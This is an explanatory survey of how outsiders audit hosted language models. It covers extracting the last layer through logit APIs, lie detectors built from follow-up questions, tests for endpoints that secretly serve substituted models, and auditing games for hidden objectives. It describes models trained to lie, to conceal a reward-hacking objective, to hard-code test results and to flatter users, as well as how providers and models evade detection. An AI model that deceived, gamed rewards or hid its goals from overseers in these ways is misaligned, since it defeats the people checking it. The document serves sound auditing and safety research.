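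An auditor could use the subspace that the logits occupy to detect unannounced updates. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the company has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the last layer has changed, as it would after full fine-tuning. An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model under its own name, although the company could avoid a match with a little fine-tuning.

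Anyone who has recovered the subspace can make up logits that lie in it, so this signature is easy to forge. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, propose one that is harder to forge. Because the model scales its hidden states to a fixed length, they lie on a sphere, and the last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Anyone who knows the ellipsoid can easily check whether an output lies on it, but working out the ellipsoid from outputs is hard. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that the queries alone would cost about $150,000. For a model with 70 billion weights, they extrapolate that calculating the ellipsoid would take thousands of years.

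They suggest that a law could require companies to give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user then sued over a harmful answer and the company denied producing it, the third party could check whether the log-probabilities came from the company's model. This would work only if the API returned log-probabilities, and by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning them, for a handful of models. If an API returns only text, an auditor has to test a model's identity statistically, from many sampled answers.

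### What the last layer says about behaviour

An auditor can use this method to check a developer's claim about a model's width, or about which model it is serving. The method cannot verify claims about safety, because two models of the same width can behave completely differently. Recovering the last layer also does not give an auditor the gradient needed to search for failures, because the gradient depends on all the other layers, which remain unknown.

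Even the width is reliable only if the developer doesn't try to disguise it. One defence proposed by Carlini and colleagues appends random numbers to the hidden state and matching columns to the last layer. This made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide and barely changed its predictions. A company could use the same trick to make a model look bigger than it is. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also proposes altering the logits to hide the width, using ideas from watermarking.

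Later research has recovered information from the logits that is more closely related to a model's behaviour. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) uses the logits' low-dimensional structure to compress log-probabilities from several steps of an answer, then reconstructs the hidden prompt that led to it. In one test, this method recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for earlier methods. An auditor could use it to find out what instructions a company gives its model, but not whether the model follows them.

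Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank beyond the last layer. They built matrices from a model's logits for many combinations of prompts and responses, and found that these matrices also have approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. This suggests that planned queries could reveal regularities in a model's outputs as well as in how it is built, but nobody has yet used the result to audit a closed model.

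### The API changes of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how they notified the affected companies in December and waited the standard 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited requests that combined a bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered the bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

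OpenAI's customers noticed the change when their code stopped working. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* worked out that the bias still affected which tokens the model chose, but not the returned log-probabilities. The attack is still possible, because an auditor can look for the bias at which one token overtakes another, but the best method of this kind that Carlini and colleagues tested needs 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25.

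The two groups disagreed about whether companies should close the leak. Carlini and colleagues considered it a security flaw. They saw no immediate practical consequences of exposing the last layer, and feared mainly that later attacks would go further. Finlayson and colleagues called the leak a feature and argued that companies should keep it, because it lets customers detect changes to a model and hold the company to account.

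Khilar's analysis suggests that the attack is unlikely to extend to deeper layers, which favours keeping log-probabilities available. But companies have other reasons to withhold them. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, lists functional imitation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the API's outputs, alongside exact extraction. Full lists of probabilities make this imitation easier. They could also help attackers recover hidden prompts.

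The restriction also affected honest auditors. The forum user had been using the bias to read the probabilities of a few chosen tokens, which is also a natural way to audit a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an applicant's name makes a model more likely to answer "reject". Before March 2024, one request per name gave the probability of "reject", however small it was. Since then, the API has returned that probability only if "reject" is among the most likely tokens. Otherwise the auditor has to estimate it by counting sampled answers.

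Ordinary log-probabilities still leak some information. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that a single request can reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. Numbers stored with fewer bits lie on a coarser grid, so the method searches for one constant that shifts all 20 log-probabilities onto such a grid. By this test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. An auditor could use the method to detect when a company changes a model's precision.

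Access to log-probabilities on newer models has been unreliable even where OpenAI allows it. Customers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 returned log-probabilities for one token per position but gave a server error when they asked for two or more.

The original experiment can no longer be repeated on the same models. OpenAI had already retired ada and babbage, and its *Deprecations* page listed September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for the other three.

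## Batches of fixed questions: detecting lies and substituted models

Structured probing can also show how a model behaves and which model an API is really serving, often from text alone. The auditor sends a fixed set of prompts, usually several times each. A classifier trained on labelled examples can then sort the answers into categories, such as honest answers and lies. A statistical test can check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

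An auditor searching for failing prompts chooses each query based on the previous answers. In a batched experiment, the auditor can fix the prompts, the number of repetitions and the analysis before sending any queries. The auditor can then calculate in advance how small an effect the experiment would detect, and can't choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

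Asking a model whether it has just lied does not work well. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying. They instead asked it 48 yes/no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Of these, 24 were about lying in general, 10 were about simple facts, and 14 were ambiguous or meaningless, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. To exclude honest mistakes, they counted a false answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked in the normal way.

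Each question went into a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer could not influence the next. An API makes this easy, because every request contains the whole conversation and the auditor can send the same one 48 times with different endings. The answers become a list of ones (yes) and zeros (no), and a logistic regression turns the list into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)))

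Here xᵢ is the answer to question i (1 for yes, 0 for no), and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b. Suppose there are three questions with weights 2, −1 and 1.5, and b is −1. The answers yes, no, yes give 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, which is a 92% probability of a lie. The answers no, yes, no give −1 − 1 = −2, which is a 12% probability.

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5 by instructing it to lie or to be truthful, and trained the detector on 70% of them. They then tested it, without retraining, on other kinds of lies and other models. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

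| Source of the lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie, on new topics | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, playing a role with a motive to lie | 0.76 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Four versions of LLaMA 30B fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
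| Five versions of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The detector transferred to other models far better than the researchers had expected, and they do not fully understand why. But it did worse than chance on one of the LLaMA 7B versions and on agreement with the user, which is probably the most common of these failures in everyday use. An auditor using the detector on an unfamiliar model would not know in advance how well it would work.

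Log-probabilities made the detector more sensitive, because a lie may shift the probability of "yes" without changing the answer. They raised the AUROC for agreement with the user from 0.42 to 0.74. They mattered most for the ambiguous questions. On lies about a single topic, a detector that used only those questions scored 0.55 with yes/no answers and 0.99 with log-probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues had hoped that ambiguous questions would catch more capable liars, since these have no obviously safe answer. If an API does not return log-probabilities, the auditor has to estimate them from repeated answers.

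The detector seems to measure a model's inclination to lie more than the falsehood of a single answer. Its score had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so, and it missed earlier lies when the prompt told the model to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. A model that tells one lie for a particular reason and is otherwise honest should therefore be harder to catch, which fits the lower score in the role-plays.

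A detector with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, it flags 90 lies and 495 honest answers, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. The auditor also has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm, and Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some of their experiments needed a different threshold from the rest. Setting the threshold takes labelled examples from the model under audit. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, tested newer models and compared detection from text with detection from hidden states.

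### Predicting a model's errors from follow-up questions

Follow-up questions can also reveal honest mistakes. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model roughly 50 questions after each answer, such as whether it could explain the answer. They trained a linear classifier on the probability of "yes" for each question, along with a few measures of the model's confidence, to predict whether the answer was correct.

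On school-level maths problems, the classifier predicted GPT-4o-mini's errors with an AUROC of 0.73, while the best rival method scored 0.55. On programming problems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.56. Asking the model how confident it was did little better than chance on both kinds of problem.

Sam and colleagues also compared their follow-up questions with a white-box method on open Llama 3 models, a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden state at the last token. On open-ended questions, the follow-up method usually predicted errors at least as well as the classifier. It also transferred better. When both were trained on one set of questions and tested on another, the follow-up method scored 0.90 and the classifier 0.49, which is no better than guessing. With the two sets swapped, the scores were 0.79 and 0.50.

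Sam and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the small number of inputs. A classifier that reads a hidden state receives thousands of numbers, so it can easily learn something peculiar to the training questions. The comparison covers only one simple way of reading hidden states, and an auditor with the weights could also ask the follow-up questions, so the result does not show that access to the weights is useless for this task.

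The method needs token probabilities, which makes it grey-box. When Sam and colleagues estimated the probabilities from sampled answers instead, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 fell by less than two points in the one test they report. But sampling takes more requests. With ten samples per question, an auditor would need about 500 requests to check a single answer.

Sam and colleagues also used these answers to detect a hidden instruction. They told some copies of GPT-4o-mini to insert bugs into the code they wrote, and a classifier trained on answers from such copies recognised all of them in the test. Another classifier distinguished Llama models of different sizes almost perfectly. An auditor could use this method to catch a provider that charges for a large model and serves a small one.

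### Testing whether an endpoint serves the published model

Many companies sell access to the same open models. Some save money by quantising them (storing the weights with fewer bits) and don't always tell their customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises by comparing the endpoint's answers with answers from the published weights.

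The comparison is a two-sample test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. To measure how far apart they are, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(y, y′) count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. For answers from the reference P and the endpoint Q,

MMD = E[k(P, P)] + E[k(Q, Q)] − 2 E[k(P, Q)]

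The first two terms measure how similar two answers from the same source are on average, and the third measures how similar two answers from different sources are. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The published model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20% of the time, and the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the published model match with probability 0.68, and two from the endpoint match with probability 0.50. An answer from the published model matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.50. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two sources were the same.

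Estimates from a limited number of answers vary by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large the MMD could be by chance alone. The auditor can find out with a permutation test, which pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

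In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, with at most 50 tokens per answer. The test's median power was 77.4%, so it detected a typical change to the model about three times out of four. The changes included quantisation and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every time when one model was replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

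Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A test at the 1% level should wrongly flag fewer than one of the 31 on average, so chance cannot explain the result. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Testing the most expensive endpoint with one set of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93.

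A provider may fail the test because it added a watermark or made a mistake in its sampling settings, so a failure does not prove fraud or even lower quality. Differences in accuracy on programming tasks correlated only moderately with the MMD. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that none of the companies knew about the research before publication.

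The test needs a trustworthy reference. A closed model has no published weights to serve as one, so the auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both answered maths and science questions differently from the official versions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

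### Providers that try to hide a substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested detection methods against providers that try to evade them. Quantisation alone defeated several methods. Classifiers that tell different models' writing apart with about 98% accuracy were only about 50% accurate at telling a model from its quantised version. Benchmark scores also barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. When asked about their identity, models named their family and developer but could not reliably give their size, and a provider can change even the name they give with a hidden instruction.

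Gao's test also lost power when the provider sent only some requests to the substitute. When a quantised model answered 20% of requests, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. The test weakens because the MMD falls to s² times its full value when a share s of the answers comes from the substitute. In the colour example, a 20% share lowers the MMD from 0.18 to 0.0072, and an auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

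The two groups disagree about smaller models. Gao and colleagues report good power against 8-bit quantisation, while Cai and colleagues found power below 20% even when the provider used a quantised model for every answer. Before relying on a pass, an auditor should run the test on a known substitute of the same kind to see how often the test detects it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests, on 16 models, a method that also estimates what share of requests an intermediary sends to a different model.

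A provider can also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model. This is easy if the prompts come from a public benchmark or ask the model its name, so an auditor should keep the prompts private and make them look like ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers works reliably against a determined provider. As an alternative, they discuss trusted hardware, which can prove to a customer what code and weights a server is running. It reduced the server's output by less than 3% in their test with 64 simultaneous requests, but the provider has to agree to use it.

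A substitute may also be a fine-tuned copy of another company's model. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) uses transfer between models to detect this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ask an open model to pick a random letter and search for short prefixes that make it pick a particular one, discarding any that also work on an unrelated model. They then try the remaining prefixes on the suspect model. If the two models are unrelated, each prefix should produce its letter about once in 26 attempts, so 100 prefixes should give about four successes, and the probability of 12 or more is about 0.0005. The method detected every fine-tuned copy of three open language models, even when it used only the text of the answers.

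### Tracking changes over months

An auditor can detect unannounced changes to a closed model by comparing the API's current answers with its earlier ones. Repeating Gao's test every hour would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced this to $0.14 by sending the single letter "x" as the prompt and requesting one token of output with its log-probabilities.

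Log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because the server processes each request alongside other customers' requests and may run them on different hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over many requests and tests whether the averages have changed. On 290 altered versions of five open models, it had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Gao's test with a similar number of samples per prompt. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

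Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two of the companies they contacted did not reply, and two declined to share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The group therefore developed a second method that needs only text, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are tied. The probability of choosing the first of the two is

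p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

where Δ is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With a tie, p is 50% at any temperature. If an update to the model opens a gap of 0.01, p rises to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and an auditor would need about 630,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough.

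To find tied prompts, the method sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give different answers. Later it sends five of these prompts three times each. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to a tied prompt 25% of the time, but would do so for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. In the experiments, several prompts also worked better than one for the same total number of answers.

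Over 23 days, daily checks of 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. In a separate test, the method found tied prompts on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. It failed on two of the others because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. OpenAI's strongest models also hide their reasoning.

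### Planning a batch

These results suggest that in any batched experiment, the auditor should request a fixed version of the model, not a general name that the provider can point at a newer one. This doesn't guarantee that the provider will serve that version, since the Mistral model that Together AI redirected had a version number in its name.

The requests should go out in random order. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 job applications with women's names in the morning and the same applications with men's names in the afternoon. If the provider updates the model at noon, the update will look like discrimination. If the order is random, the update affects both groups about equally.

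The auditor should also repeat a few control prompts throughout the experiment, because randomising the order does not reveal whether the model was updated. The single letter or the tied prompts would work well because they cost almost nothing and are sensitive to small changes in the model. If the responses to these controls change halfway through, the auditor can analyse the two halves separately.

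For every request, the auditor should record the model name, time, endpoint, full prompt, temperature, length limit and raw response, including errors and refusals. Missing settings can make a result impossible to interpret. Cai and colleagues point out that if a provider does not disclose its temperature, a low benchmark score could come from a high temperature or a cheaper model.

An auditor who runs many tests also needs a stricter threshold for each. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues applied it when combining three sets of prompts, testing each at 0.33% instead of 1%. Continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold, because hourly tests at the 1% level would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint per year. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues required a jump of at least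 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

A fixed plan also suits asynchronous batch endpoints, which accept many requests at once and return the answers later at a lower price. With OpenAI's batch discount, the same budget buys twice as many answers. However, the provider may process these requests on different hardware, and the resulting small numerical differences could look like a change in the model. The control prompts and any reference answers should therefore go through the same endpoint.

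### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, and for any large number n of clean queries it is roughly 3/n. A service that handles ten million requests a day could therefore still fail 10,000 times a day. The auditor would need 30 million clean queries to lower the bound to one failure a day. At GPT-6 Astra's price and 1,000 output tokens per answer, the output would cost $1.5 million, or half that with the batch discount.

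The calculation assumes the queries are independent. An auditor who sends 30 prompts 100 times each also has 3,000 answers, but if the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, they count as only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Repeating a prompt shows how often the model fails on it, but how precisely the auditor can estimate the failure rate across all prompts depends mainly on the number of different prompts tried.

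It also assumes that the judge, human or automated, recognises every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Even with a perfect judge, the bound applies only to the source from which the auditor drew the prompts, because the formula describes the average failure rate over that source. If the prompts came from ordinary customer traffic, the bound does not cover attackers, who choose unusual inputs to make the model fail, or customers who write in a language the sample left out.

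The sample also provides little evidence about rare situations. If one request in 1,000 concerns a medical emergency, a sample of 3,000 contains about three of them. Even if all three answers are clean, the failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 63%. An auditor who cares about emergencies should test them separately.

### Choosing queries as the audit proceeds

With a fixed random sample, the auditor uses much of the query budget on inputs that provide little information. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the inputs during the audit. Their method, BAFA, estimates how much better a model works for one group of people than for another, measured as the difference between the two groups' AUROCs. For a model that scores comments for toxicity, for example, a group's AUROC measures how well the scores separate toxic comments from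 harmless ones.

BAFA starts with a small random sample, then trains two surrogate models that both reproduce the scores received so far, within a tolerance. It pushes one towards the largest possible difference between the groups and the other towards the smallest, which gives an interval for the difference. The next queries are the texts on which the surrogates disagree most, and the interval narrows as the new scores rule out more of the possible values. The surrogates don't have to be good copies of the audited model, because BAFA uses them mainly to choose queries.

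Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws at random from each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below a chosen limit.

| Audited model | Permitted error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
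| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a favourable case. The researchers had deliberately given the classifier a large bias, and its design was similar to that of the surrogates. On GPT-4.1-mini, the saving was about fivefold, and BAFA did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The real difference between men and women on that model was only 0.02 to 0.045, so even the stricter error limit was about as large as the smallest differences.

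The researchers could measure these errors because they knew the true difference. An auditor would have to rely on the width of BAFA's interval. The interval contained the true difference more than 95% of the time for the hate speech classifier but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, so Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating it as a guarantee when the surrogates differ in design from the audited model. They also stress that it applies only to the chosen measure and inputs, at one moment. BAFA needs a large pool of texts with known correct answers and group labels, and considerable computing power to retrain the surrogates after each round.

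Auditors can also build a large sample together. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors query the same model with their own texts and exchange only summary statistics. The combined estimate covers more kinds of people than any one auditor's estimate would, and no auditor has to reveal individual records.

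## Auditors with and without access to model internals, compared

Most of the methods described so far make up for missing access with more queries or more computing on the auditor's own machines. To measure how far these can replace access, Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power performing the same audits. Other researchers planted secrets in models and had teams of people, or AI agents, look for them with and without tools that read a model's internals. Seeing the internals helped a great deal in some of these tests and hardly at all in others.

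### An exchange rate between access, data and compute

Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and outputs a verdict, such as the probability that a reply is a lie. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on examples with known answers and tested them on new ones. They varied three resources:

- **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe sees only the model's output. The next level adds the logit or the log-probabilities, and each further level adds a hidden layer, starting with the one closest to the output.
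- **Data.** This is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has.
- **Compute.** This is the number of parameters in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds, then drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. If the same line passes through deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other without losing performance. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

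Another audit method might use the same resources better, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve. The contour plots also show only the run that did best on the test data out of 64, which somewhat overstates the performance of every combination.

### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have gaps of many sizes. The probe had to estimate the gap of a held-out classifier using 4 to 100 queries.

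Access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain all the necessary information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. This supports Cen and Alur's view that black-box access is sufficient for requirements about rates.

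Access to model internals mattered much more when the developer was dishonest. In this task, the auditor sends an input and the developer returns the model's response to a different input. To make the false answer look plausible, Goyal and colleagues picked the nearest input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence. They then gave the probe an honest and a manipulated response to each query and tested whether it could tell them apart.

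A probe that saw only the prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its number of queries or parameters. On average, access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first hidden layer by 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the input that the model actually processed.

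The chance-level result is partly due to the experiment's design. An auditor cannot detect a swap from a bare "yes" without some idea of the right answer, and each classifier here had its own randomly generated task. Real auditors often know some of the right answers. The developer in the experiment also handed over genuine activations from the other input. A developer willing to falsify answers might invent activations too, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder but did not test.

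These classifiers took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers of at most 32 units. The probes also needed more than 1,000 classifiers with known answers to train on, and nobody could assemble that many large language models. The experiments are therefore a reason to expect that access to internals matters little for averages and more for manipulation, but the exact figures are weak evidence about commercial models.

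### Lies by four language models

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. Honest mistakes do not count as lies. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

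| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The scores are average AUROCs. Access to a single hidden layer raised the score slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, and the best result came from using both. Almost all the benefit of hidden layers came from the one nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

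The benefit of full access differed between models. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was the only model on which more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who set an access requirement by testing one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

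All these scores come from lies that the model told under instruction. Its hidden states may carry traces of that instruction, and a probe could score well by detecting those traces instead of the lie. Goyal and colleagues checked this by testing the same probes on other kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The probes' scores dropped most when a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, falling to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. On Llama, they dropped least in a game whose hidden instructions can also tell the model to lie, which fits the suspicion about what the probes had learned.

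On these unfamiliar lies, more transcripts or more access sometimes made the probe worse. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more transcripts lowered the average score by 0.015 to 0.028, probably because the probe overfitted to the lies it was trained on. For lies under pressure, the score was highest with access to log-probabilities and fell as hidden layers were added. Similarly, Sam and colleagues' hidden-state classifier failed on new questions, but their follow-up questions still worked.

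*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, compared deception detectors that have access to a model's internals with black-box ones. According to Goyal and colleagues, it found that the detectors with access performed only slightly better. An auditor who can't get hidden states therefore loses a lot when looking for a familiar kind of lie with few examples, but may lose little when the kind of lie is new, because neither method is reliable there.

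### Looking for a hidden objective

To use a lie detector, an auditor must already know what to ask. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case, where the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded its answers, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

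Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the model's hidden objective. Those three could use the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only API access. This is the best-known evidence that auditors need more than an API, but it comes from one model and one API team. It also does not show how much the weights and the training data each contributed, because the successful teams had both.

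Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. The models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. The researchers trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to its behaviour.

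The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
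| Chat and replies with a fixed beginning | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to model internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent all the results. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

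The tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they did about 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. No tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than about 2 points on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training.

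One reason is that the agent often failed to use its tools' output. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features listed "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", a strong clue to the behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench therefore measures what a small agent can do with internals more than how much information they contain. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow somewhat as agents improve.

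The tools still helped in particular cases. Some models criticised AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. In one type of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with interpretable features, in 14 with a second model that describes activations in words, and in 15 by fixing the beginning of the model's replies. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that used internals helped with those, but when the models wrote the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

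These results are encouraging for auditors limited to queries. Sheshadri and colleagues class all these tools as black-box, but the best ones need more control than many commercial APIs provide. To get a model to continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, the auditor has to bypass the chat format, which OpenAI's chat endpoint applies on the server. An outside auditor using such an endpoint would get results closer to the 35.5% for plain chat.

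### How the test models affect the comparison

Researchers built the models investigated in all these games, and how they trained them can favour one kind of tool. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined this for "model organisms", models trained to show a known behaviour so that researchers can test ways of finding it. They took 80 such models from an earlier project, each with a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained them on the same rules with a different method.

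The original models had lost some of their general ability. On a conversation test, they scored 85.7% as well as the model they came from. Some answered only "yes" or "no", even when asked for reasons, which made them hard to investigate by chatting. Retraining restored much of the lost ability.

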